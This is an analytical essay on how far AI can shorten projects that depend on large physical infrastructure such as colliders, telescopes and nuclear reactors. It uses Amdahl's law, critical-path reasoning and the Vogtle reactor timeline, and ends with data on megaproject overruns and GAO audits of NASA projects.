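# Whether AI can speed science that depends on large physical infrastructure

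## Sciences that wait for large machines

Some sciences depend on evidence that only very large machines can collect. Particle physicists need colliders, astronomers need telescopes and spacecraft, and fusion researchers need devices that can hold a gas hotter than the core of the Sun. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists use neutron sources and X-ray lasers too expensive for any one university. Several governments often share the cost, and decades can pass between the first proposal and the first result. Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps researchers in these fields read, calculate, write software and analyse data, but how far it can shorten the wait for the machines is much less clear.

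In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines an AI system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that five things would still limit such a system: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. His example of a lack of data is particle physics, where researchers have too little accelerator data to choose between their many theories. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps "by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator". If he is right, AI will help such a science mainly by helping people plan, pay for, build and run a machine, and much of that work is not reasoning.

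The record of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives Amodei some support. In 2012 physicists using it found the Higgs boson, the last missing piece of the Standard Model, the set of equations for the known elementary particles. They had also hoped to find particles outside the Standard Model, but none appeared, as Quanta Magazine's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026) recounts. Physicists still needed the collisions to narrow down their theories. A theorist told CERN Courier that LHC data had left many versions of the theories popular in the 1980s and 1990s "dead or on life support", though some ideas from the early 2000s survive.

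Scientific American's opinion article *Which Should Come First in Physics* blames the stagnation of fundamental physics on careless choices of experiments rather than a shortage of them, and regards much of the money as wasted. On that view, better advice from AI could help a great deal before construction begins. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more mildly that even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale that no person could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. Amodei expects some hard limits to loosen over the years as intelligence is used to work around them. The experiments that AI recommends would still have to be built.

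### Large research facilities and their eight stages

A large research facility here means a machine or site that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more and is shared by many scientists. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, uses the broader term "research infrastructure". Its examples include the LHC, which smashes protons together; the European Spallation Source in Sweden, a neutron source for studying the structure of materials; and the European XFEL near Hamburg, which fires X-ray flashes short enough to catch molecules in motion. Big Think's *Expecting the unexpected* puts the cost of the LHC at about $5 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run, and the cost of its successor at between $10 billion and $20 billion. At such prices the world often has only one or two machines of a kind, and researchers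 compete for time on them.

The life of a facility falls into eight stages:

1. Decision and funding: scientists make the case for the machine, and governments or agencies agree to pay.
2. Design: physicists and engineers turn a concept into drawings and specifications that a factory can work from.
3. Permits: authorities examine the site, the environmental effects and the safety case.
4. Procurement: the project orders its materials and components, some of them years before anyone can install them.
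5. Construction and assembly: crews dig, build, install and connect.
6. Commissioning: staff switch the finished machine on in steps, test it and bring it to working performance.
7. Operation: the machine collects data, with long shutdowns for repairs and upgrades.
8. Analysis: researchers turn the recorded data into results.

Projects follow this order only loosely. Planners start on permits while engineers are still designing, and operation stops for more construction at every major upgrade. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the LHC, describes teams that finish and test one subsystem while the equipment next to it is still under construction. Because steps overlap, the date of the first result depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, and saving a year on a step outside that chain does not bring the result sooner.

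### Five kinds of limit

Whether AI could shorten a step depends on what determines how long it takes. These factors fall into five kinds, and most stages involve more than one.

A step is *thinking-limited* when the time it takes depends on reasoning, calculation, drafting or coordination. One example is calculating where thousands of magnets must sit to keep a particle beam on course, which better software speeds up directly. A step is *labour-limited* when the time it takes depends on skilled physical work, such as welding together the sections of the vacuum vessel at ITER, the fusion device that an international partnership is building in southern France. More welders or capable robots would speed up that work.

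A step is *supply-limited* when the project can go no faster than a few factories can deliver. Very few firms can cast the glass for the largest telescope mirrors, so an observatory has to wait its turn. A step is *institution-limited* when it cannot proceed until a person or body with the authority to pay, consent, license or accept a risk has acted. The operators of a neutron source may not switch on the beam until the radiation-safety regulator allows it. A step is *physics-limited* when a natural process sets how long it takes. Concrete has to cure, magnets have to cool, rare particle decays occur at their own rate, and a spacecraft bound for Saturn coasts for years.

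Amodei's list of limits overlaps with this one. His "speed of the outside world" and "physical laws" cover most steps limited by physics, and his "constraints from humans" covers institutional limits. He doesn't list skilled workers or factory capacity separately, which matter more for building a collider than for the biology that fills much of his essay.

Several limits can slow the commissioning of a superconducting collider at once. Its magnets work only at a few degrees above absolute zero, and they must cool slowly because metal that shrinks unevenly can crack or pull joints apart. Technicians have to find and repair leaks that appear during cooling. Engineers have to work out why a circuit behaves oddly, and a replacement part may have to come from a supplier abroad. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* warns that powering, pressure tests and cool-down can all create hazards before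 the machine reaches its intended working state, so safety staff must also approve each stage. An AI system that diagnosed every electrical fault within a minute would remove only one of these causes of delay.

### If reasoning became abundant

Suppose that thinking stopped being a constraint altogether. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, starts from this premise: AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that one can do at a computer. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, sets aside whether or when this will happen and asks what would then limit science. He calls his answer the scarcity inversion. Hypotheses, software and analysis become plentiful, and four other things become the scarce resources:

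- selection, meaning the choice of which questions deserve further work
- physical access, meaning the chance to test a proposal by experiment or observation
- validation, meaning the work of establishing which claims the evidence supports
- accountable institutional authority, meaning someone who can approve an action or accept a risk and answer for the outcome.

He illustrates this with an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own) propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut the number to forty. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Researchers then have to tie the measurements to calibration records and processing history before they can declare a success, and a project leader may still have to choose between the more informative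 candidate and the one that an urgent mission needs. Cheaper AI reasoning would let the agents start with a million compositions, but the schedule would still have room for only two.

DeBardeleben raises the objection that selection and validation consist largely of reasoning, so capable agents should make them much easier too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made, or authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution. Agents can improve the analysis behind a decision, but they cannot remove these needs.

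The reply is strongest on measurement. It is weaker on selection and validation, because much of both is reasoning about existing data, which would come to take little effort. On authority, it depends on present arrangements, since a society could decide to let software grant a permit or release a budget. DeBardeleben argues against this because accountability works by making misuse of authority affect the future of whoever misused it, and institutions have no such hold on today's agents. That is a serious reason for caution, but it is a different kind of barrier from a physical limit such as the time a magnet takes to cool.

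Mathematics lacks most of these obstacles. An AI system can propose a proof, and a checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every logical step, can accept or reject it immediately, with no need for beam time. DeBardeleben collects results from 2026 that show the effect. In May OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September the company used as many as 10,000 agents to produce what DeBardeleben calls a claimed proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In October it released 722 manuscripts after posing about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model, and the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Human review still causes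 delays. Thang Luong, a researcher quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than mathematicians can review them.

In experimental science, AI can suggest a hypothesis quickly, but checking it is still slow. The same Google DeepMind article describes José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London whose team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before the team had published, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's research agent, and within two days it ranked the team's own explanation first among five. Having that hypothesis at the outset would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it in the lab.

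Robots can speed up some bench work. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimate that future AI could make cognitive tasks in biomedicine up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster. One automated chemistry system in their review handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate. Eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that experiments would speed up that much. Gains this large come from running many small, standard experiments in parallel and around the clock, which nobody can do with the only collider of its kind. DeBardeleben likewise expects automated laboratories to do less for fields that rely on large facilities.

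### What scientists report so far

Survey evidence is consistent with the early stages of such a shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

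Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on this checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Hall notes that the researchers recruited their sample through online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. The answers are the scientists' own impressions. A longer list of untested ideas can be a sign of a healthy field as well as a blocked one, and a quarter of the sample is reducing its backlog. The survey covers science in general, so it gives only indirect evidence about people who wait for a telescope or a neutron beam.

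Hermle, Jones and Althoff classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). They found that scientists used Claude heavily for data analysis and writing and hardly at all for the tasks least suited to AI, which include most physical work. Using an economic model of statistics and computer science, they estimated that present AI abilities could roughly double research output, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it as much as 15 or 16 times. They present these figures as scenarios that rest on assumptions, and they chose two fields that involve little physical work.

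*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academic users of ChatGPT, reports that 98 percent of its survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it helps them finish research tasks sooner. The study cautions that faster work on some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. The overall gain depends on the share of total time that the slow tasks take up, a relation computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

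## How total time changes when some stages get faster

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up part of a job when the parts follow one another:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the faster method affects, *s* is the factor by which that part speeds up, and *S* is the factor by which the whole job speeds up. Suppose a telescope takes 20 years from proposal to first result, and steps limited by thinking take half of that time. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, those ten years become one, so the project takes 11 years and *S* is about 1.8. Thinking a hundred times faster raises *S* to 1.98. *S* can never pass 2, because the other ten years remain.

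As *s* grows without limit, *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*). A thinking-limited share of 20 percent limits the overall speedup to 1.25 times, and a share of 80 percent limits it to 5 times. Unless *p* is close to 1, estimating *p* well matters more than estimating how fast AI will become. When several stages speed up by different factors, dividing each stage's share of the original time by its own factor and adding the results gives the new total as a fraction of the original.

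### Steps that run side by side

Amdahl's law applies to steps done one after another, but a large project runs many steps at once. The hypothetical collider project below has five steps.

| Step | Length in months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Dig the tunnel | 40 | the project begins |
| Make the magnets | 52 | the project begins |
| Write the control software | 30 | the project begins |
| Install the magnets | 20 | tunnel and magnets are ready |
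| Commission the machine | 12 | installation and software are ready |

The critical path, from making the magnets through installation to commissioning, takes 84 months. The chain through the tunnel takes 72 months, and the chain through the software takes only 42. If AI wrote the software in 3 months instead of 30, the machine would still be ready in month 84.

The faster software saves no time on the project because it is not on the critical path. Applying Amdahl's law to the 154-month total of the five steps, of which software takes about a fifth, would wrongly predict a saving of 18 percent. The share *p* has to be a share of the critical path, which can change as steps get faster. If the factories halved the time for the magnets to 26 months, the tunnel would become the slowest input, and the project would finish only 12 months sooner, in month 72.

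In a real project the critical path can be hard to find. Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in the US state of Georgia, are power plants rather than research facilities, but they went through the same stages, and the state's utility regulator published detailed reports on them. According to ENR's *Vogtle monitors nuke project may not complete until 2024*, the state's construction monitor found that Unit 3 had eight "near critical paths" within hours of one another, so the critical path changed from day to day. The eight included testing a cooling system and redoing electrical work in the control room. Speeding up one of them would have saved only a few hours, so saving a month would have meant shortening all eight by a month.

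### The Genesis Mission target for reactors

The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI across its national laboratories. One of its projects, Prometheus, under Idaho National Laboratory, is meant to bring nuclear reactors into service sooner. The Department of Energy wants design and licensing workflows to go ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster, "laying the foundation" for the industry to halve deployment time. Argonne National Laboratory, a partner, lists halving deployment time among the project's own aims.

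These numbers are consistent only if the stages take certain shares of the time today. Let *d* be the share for design and licensing, *m* the share for manufacturing, and *c* the share for everything else, chiefly construction and testing. If the stages run in a row and *c* keeps its present length, then

*d* + *m* + *c* = 1

*d*/10 + *m*/3 + *c* = 0.5

The two equations have three unknowns, so we have to guess one share. If manufacturing takes up *m* = 0.20 of the original time, design and licensing take up *d* = 0.41, and construction and testing take up *c* = 0.39. In a ten-year project, design and licensing would shrink from about four years to five months and manufacturing from two years to eight months, while construction and testing would still take nearly four years. Even if design, licensing and manufacturing took no time at all, the project would be only about 2.5 times faster (1/0.39).

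Other guesses for *m* do not change the result much. If manufacturing took no time today, *d* would be 0.56 and *c* 0.44. If design and licensing took no time, *m* would be 0.75 and *c* 0.25. So *c* must be between 0.25 and 0.44, and even if AI cut the time for the other stages to zero, the project would be between 2.25 and 4 times as fast.

John Wagner, director of Idaho National Laboratory, gave a more ambitious figure at a House hearing in January 2026, saying that Prometheus "promises up to fivefold schedule acceleration", according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. Speeding up design, licensing and manufacturing alone could not achieve that while *c* is above 0.2. With the shares worked out above, construction and testing would have to go about 4.2 times faster as well. Wagner was describing a demonstration reactor that AI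 systems would design, make and run with little human help, so he may not have been measuring the speedup against a commercial plant.

The planners intend to shorten construction too. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* set a goal of "at least 2x schedule acceleration" across the stages from design to operation, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* page lists construction sequencing and inspection among the tasks for AI. Neither gives a separate figure for construction. If construction does speed up, halving the schedule becomes easier and the limits on *c* loosen.

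So far these are goals. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) announced a federal award of $60 million over three years, and the laboratory plans to deploy the full platform by March 2027. Argonne reports that the team has already cut engineering analysis from days to hours. That is a large gain on one task, but it gives little idea of how much sooner a licence would arrive. Idaho has promised to measure every gain against a baseline it documents beforehand.

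### The calendar of Vogtle 3 and 4

Vogtle's dates allow a check on these shares. The table follows Unit 3 from its licence application to the sale of power. The licensing dates come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* and from the finding the commission published before the reactor could load fuel (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2022). World Nuclear News' *Second new US reactor in a week under way* covers the first work on site, and Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) gives the start of commercial operation. The date of the main test comes from *Direct Testimony of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr., Ph.D* (2021), which two of the state's monitors gave to the regulator.

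| Date | Milestone for Unit 3 | Months since application |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2008 | The owner applies for a licence to build and operate | 0 |
| Mid-2009 | Site preparation begins | about 15 |
| 10 February 2012 | The Commission issues the licence | 46 |
| March 2013 | First concrete | about 60 |
| 25 April 2021 | Hot functional testing begins | 157 |
| 3 August 2022 | The Commission finds that the plant meets its licence criteria | 172 |
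| 31 July 2023 | Commercial operation | 184 |

Licensing took 46 of the 184 months, or 25 percent. Another 13 months passed between the licence and the first concrete, partly because the owner had to amend the licence to use a different concrete mix. Construction and testing took the remaining 125 months, or 68 percent. Unit 4 shared the application and joined the grid in March 2024, so licensing took about 24 percent of its total time.

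With these shares, licensing ten times faster would have saved 42 months and made Unit 3 about 1.3 times faster. To halve the total time, manufacturing would also have to account for 41 percent of the whole period, which is more than half the time after the licence. The calendar does not show manufacturing as a separate stage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A series of firsts delivers new Plant Vogtle units* (2025), the owner signed its engineering, procurement and construction contract in 2008, so it could place orders while the regulator was still reviewing the application. If manufacturing counts as part of construction, everything after the licence would have to go about 1.6 times faster to halve the total time.

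The target fits Vogtle's original schedule much better than it fits what happened. The owners expected Unit 3 to enter service in 2016, according to the Energy Information Administration. On that plan, the actual licensing period would have taken up 44 to 50 percent of the total time, close to the 41 percent calculated above. Construction delays lengthened the total and so reduced licensing's share of it. Faster design and licensing would therefore shorten a project that builds on time by a larger proportion than one that runs years late.

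The 25 percent figure for *d* is rough. Westinghouse began designing the AP1000 reactor before 2008, and counting that work would raise *d* for the first plants. A later plant that reuses the finished design would have a smaller *d*.

The licensing dates also show why a tenfold cut in total time would be hard to achieve. A tenth of 46 months is less than five months, and the last stage alone took six. The Commission's staff issued their final safety report, the main safety document, on 5 August 2011, and the commissioners decided on the application on 9 February 2012, after a hearing in September. The department's target is for "workflows", so it may refer to the hours that engineers and lawyers spend on an application. AI could cut those hours tenfold while the applicant still waited years for the decision.

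### Late deliveries and repeated work

The calculations so far use a known length for each step. Two other effects can lengthen a project even when every crew works at its planned speed.

A step that needs many inputs cannot start until the last one arrives. If assembling a detector requires 20 deliveries, each with an independent 95 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With 100 such deliveries, it falls below 1 percent. Early deliveries do not make up for late ones. In real projects, deliveries are rarely independent, since one shortage can hold up several suppliers. Delays therefore tend to occur together, which makes the chance that all 20 deliveries arrive on time somewhat higher than 36 percent.

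Hot functional testing at Vogtle was a step of this kind. Before loading fuel, operators run the reactor's pumps to bring the cooling system to its normal temperature and pressure, which tests almost the whole plant at once. In December 2020 the company expected to begin the test in about five weeks, but it began after about 18. Roetger and Jacobs attributed the delay mainly to construction crews finishing and handing over systems late.

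AI might improve the odds of on-time delivery without making any factory faster, for example by spotting a late order early enough for the project to find another supplier. If each of the 20 deliveries became 99 percent reliable instead of 95 percent, the chance that all of them arrive on time would rise from 36 to 82 percent. Whether software can achieve this depends on why the parts are late, because early warning is of little use if only one firm makes the part.

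The other effect is rework. Suppose one attempt at a step takes time *T* and has a chance *q* of producing a defective result that the crew must do again. The repeat can fail too, so the expected time is *T*(1 + *q* + *q*² + ...), which adds up to

*T* / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is the chance that an attempt must be repeated, a step takes 1.43 times as long as a perfect first attempt when *q* is 0.3, and 1.11 times as long when *q* is 0.1. Cutting *q* from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore saves 22 percent of the step's time, even if nobody works faster. The saving is larger if repairs take longer than the original work, as they often do when crews must first remove whatever they have installed on top. If each repeat takes twice as long as the first attempt, the same cut in *q* saves 34 percent.

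Plant Vogtle needed a lot of rework. Capitol Beat's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission probe behind another delay at Plant Vogtle* (2021) cites construction monitor William Jacobs as saying that electrical cables were too close together in more than 600 places and needed correcting. Jacobs also said that 60 percent of the components needed for hot functional testing had failed, which delayed the test. Using that failure rate as *q* would make a step take 2.5 times as long, but the formula is only a rough guide because a failed component may need a small repair rather than a fresh start.

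Testing can cause rework too. ENR describes a leak test of the used-fuel pool in which the test leader doubled the air pressure without proper approval. The pressure bent the floor panels so badly that the project had to order new ones, and the repairs took months. A system that checked test plans against design limits might have caught the mistake with very little thinking time. The time saved by avoiding such repairs does not appear in Amdahl's law if *p* includes only the thinking-limited steps.

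### Weak links

Economists use a similar argument for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model output as the result of many tasks that complement one another:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task with infinite output adds nothing to the sum and the total depends only on the remaining tasks. If every task but one had infinite output, *Y* would equal the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit total output weak links.

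The formula covers both cases above. When σ is 0.5, the exponents become −1 and the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. As σ approaches zero, the result depends only on the task with the smallest output, much as an assembly can't start until the last delivery arrives.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because most estimates of how easily machines replace labour lie below 1. They also note that a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. When an input becomes plentiful and its share of spending shrinks, the other inputs are probably limiting output.

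In one set of simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. This happens only after machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output.

Charles Jones, the economist who wrote that paper with Tonetti, makes the case for general readers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the latest version of which appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer. He observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In a May 2026 talk, Jones estimated that infinite software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of the economy. He added that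 making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from Jones's essay, but notes that he expects AI itself to keep improving very quickly.

Other writers accept the mechanism but dispute how long the weak links will last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation may come sooner than Jones allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to aim them at the bottlenecks. Coey also thinks AI may make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks themselves,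 but concedes that it is far easier to suggest such changes than to build a model with them. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper on tasks that workers do together, adds that automating the first few tasks in a group may gain almost nothing, while automating the rest gains much more, so early results from AI could understate later ones.

A very low σ is realistic for a single machine, since a collider with half its magnets does not run, even with twice the software. A whole field has more room to substitute, because physicists who cannot get a new collider can put more effort into old data or into questions that a smaller instrument can answer. Weak links may therefore hold back one facility more than they hold back the field.

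### Changing the plan

Amdahl's law, the critical path and Jones and Tonetti's model all start from a fixed list of steps. Jones and Tonetti let people find new procedures for an old task, as when farmers moved from hand tools to tractors for tilling, but the list of tasks stays the same. Project planners can change both the steps and their order. With enough AI reasoning, they could compare thousands of sequences, overlap steps that used to follow one another, and drop a step by redesigning the part that needs it. If better design cut *c* in the reactor example from 0.39 to 0.25 of the original schedule, the maximum speedup would rise from about 2.5 times to 4 times. Engineers might even spend longer on design to achieve this.

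Vogtle's owners overlapped steps without AI. They began preparing the site while the licence review was under way, and in October 2009 they asked for permission to lay reinforcing steel and concrete for the foundation before the full licence arrived. Overlap has drawbacks, though. NC WARN's *Electric customers beware* (2011), from a group that campaigned against the project, reproduces testimony by the state's monitor on the risks of a compressed schedule at Vogtle, including tired workers on extra shifts, crews crowding one another and more rework.

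The rework formula gives a rough estimate of how much rework reduces the time saved by overlapping steps. Two steps of 12 months each, with *q* at 0.1 for the later step, take 12 + 12/0.9, or 25.3 months, if done one after the other. If the later step starts six months early and *q* rises to 0.3 because crews are working from unfinished drawings, the two take 6 + 12/0.7, or 23.1 months. The overlap then saves about two months instead of six. If *q* rises above roughly 0.38, overlapping takes longer than doing the steps in sequence. AI could help by finding which steps can safely overlap and by finishing the drawings sooner, in which case faster thinking would shorten work that is not thinking-limited.

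Managers can also reorder work badly. To start hot functional testing, the company put off a large amount of construction until after the test. By Roetger and Jacobs's count, the work to be done between the test and fuel loading in May 2021 included 517 test activities and 38 systems that crews had not yet handed over, and the company had allowed 69 days for it. The company's forecasts implied that Unit 3 would be ready for fuel in September 2021, but the Commission's finding came almost 11 months later.

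Some of the analysis the project needed already existed. In June 2018 the Vogtle Monitoring Group, consultants to the staff of the state regulator, concluded that the approved date of November 2021 for Unit 3 was not achievable and that March 2023 was more likely. The company kept working to more aggressive dates, and Unit 3 entered service in July 2023, four months after the consultants' date and 20 months after the approved one.

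## How late large projects run, and why

Vogtle Unit 3 entered service about seven years later than its owners first planned. Few projects of that size finish on time. The most widely quoted evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who has collected records of large projects since the 1990s. Researchers disagree about how much to trust his figures and why projects overrun. The dispute matters for AI because better forecasts would make a project's planned dates more accurate but would not necessarily make it finish sooner.

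### Flyvbjerg's database

Flyvbjerg began collecting data on large projects because he could find no figures on how often they turned out as promised. He and his team spent five years gathering the first 258 projects, which were bridges, tunnels, roads and railways. The database now holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, the oldest dating from 1910. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner describe this work in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes at length.

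The team compares each project's final cost with the estimate just before approval, and leaves out inflation. Both choices make the reported overruns smaller. Starting from an early business case and including inflation would make some of them several times larger.

Even so, only 8.5 percent of the projects met both their cost and schedule targets, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* gives the mean cost overrun as 62 percent, but the mean varies greatly by type of project. The figures below come from the book and from an interview with Flyvbjerg in Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*.

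| Type of project | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel power | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Figures for delays are scarcer than figures for cost overruns. Nuclear plants take 65 percent longer than planned on average. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) gives a preliminary average of 45 percent for dams. Cost overruns are a poor guide to delays. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450 percent over budget but took 58 percent longer than planned, 19 years instead of 12.

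Hurley describes a separate Boston University dataset of 662 energy projects in 83 countries that gives a similar ranking. The average project cost 40 percent more than expected and finished almost two years late. Nuclear plants ran 102.5 percent over budget, while solar farms and transmission lines did best.

The averages also hide the worst cases. In Flyvbjerg's data, 55 percent of nuclear plants exceeded their budgets by at least half, and the mean overrun among those plants was 204 percent. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme results turn up far more often than a bell curve would predict. One common description of a fat tail is

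*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

This is the chance that an overrun *X* exceeds some size *x*, where *m* is the size at which the tail begins. The exponent α sets how quickly large overruns become rare. Each time the size doubles, overruns beyond it become four times rarer if α is 2, but only twice as rare if α is 1. When α is 1 or below, the theoretical mean is infinite. Real costs are finite, but in that case the average of past projects is of little use to a planner, because one new disaster can change it completely.

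*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found an α at or below 1 only in information technology. IT projects need no tunnels or rare metals, so a shortage of physical resources cannot explain their cost overruns. An earlier study of 5,392 IT projects, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), proposed that a fault in one component sets off faults in the components that depend on it, and showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce a fat tail. A collider or a fusion device also has thousands of parts that depend on one another, so its schedule might still be hard to predict even if every physical limit were removed.

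### Why repeated projects do better

Flyvbjerg attributes the gap between solar and nuclear power mainly to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels. The crew gets faster as it installs them, a fault in one does not stop the rest, and the factory can improve the next batch. Builders of nuclear plants have few chances to practise, because each plant takes years and designers usually adapt it to its site. They also can't run half a plant to see what goes wrong.

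A long project is also more exposed to outside events. Japan began building the Monju reactor in 1986 and finished in 1995, but a fire shut it down almost immediately. Scandal, court cases and maintenance faults then kept it closed for most of the next two decades. The Fukushima accident of 2011 turned the public against nuclear power, and the government abandoned Monju in 2016.

Modularity is a matter of degree. The designers of the Empire State Building made its floors as alike as they could, so that workers could repeat what they had learned. Flyvbjerg advised one company to exactly copy a nuclear plant it had recently built, even though that plant had not been a great success, because the repetition alone would help. A collider is unique as a whole, but its ring may contain thousands of nearly identical magnets, so the workers who make them can also learn through repetition.

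In *How to Solve Big Problems*, Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) compared 181 NASA space missions with 22 by SpaceX. They treat NASA as a builder of one-off missions and SpaceX as a builder of a repeatable product that it keeps improving. SpaceX took an average of 49 months from the decision to build to the first successful launch, and NASA took 82. Costs ran over the estimate by an average of 90 percent at NASA and 1 percent at SpaceX.

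The cost comparison favours SpaceX, as the two researchers acknowledge. They measured NASA from its internal budget at approval and SpaceX from its contract price, which is usually set after much of the uncertainty has gone. A company launching an improved version of its own rocket also has an easier task than a team building a Mars spacecraft with eight new instruments, which accounts for some of the difference in speed.

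Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that sells forecasts for large projects, examined 202 nuclear reactors and found that first-of-a-kind plants overran their schedules by less than later ones did. That contradicts the simple argument that first-of-a-kind projects run later, though the consultancy had schedule data for only five such plants and warned against relying on them. It also found that reactors opened in the 1980s ran later than earlier ones, and that those opened from the 1990s on ran later still. An industry can evidently build for decades without getting better at meeting its schedules, perhaps because its designs and safety rules keep changing.

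### Three audits from 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published three reviews of large projects in 2026. The reviews include projects still in progress, whereas Flyvbjerg counts only completed ones.

GAO's July report, *NASA* (2026), covers 36 projects that each cost more than $250 million. Eighteen are in development, the stage when NASA builds and tests the hardware. Measured against their baselines, their combined delays total 14 years and their overruns nearly $4.7 billion. NASA sets a baseline only after engineers complete a preliminary design, so these figures leave out any earlier slippage.

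Only two of the 18 projects slipped in the past year, by a month each, and a probe that maps the edge of the solar system launched three months early. Three projects account for nine and a half of the 14 years of accumulated delay. Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon, accounts for three of those years and nearly three quarters of the cost overrun. A quiet supersonic aircraft and a radar satellite built with India account for the other six and a half years. All three have now flown, so their delays will drop out of next year's total even if the remaining projects go no faster. The total can also rise when no project slips. It grew by 11 months this year, mainly because two projects that had finished ahead of schedule left the list.

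The total leaves out some pending delays. NASA was reviewing the cost and schedule of five of its six lunar projects, and key tests of the lunar lander were already more than a year late, though the project had not yet breached its baseline.

NASA gave varied causes for the delays. The radar satellite had to wait while investigators checked that its launcher did not have the fault that made an Indian rocket fail on another mission. The supersonic aircraft needed software updates and extra runs on the taxiway. In 2025 NASA lost nearly 22 percent of its civil servants in a government-wide cut, and 25 of the 36 projects reported being affected.

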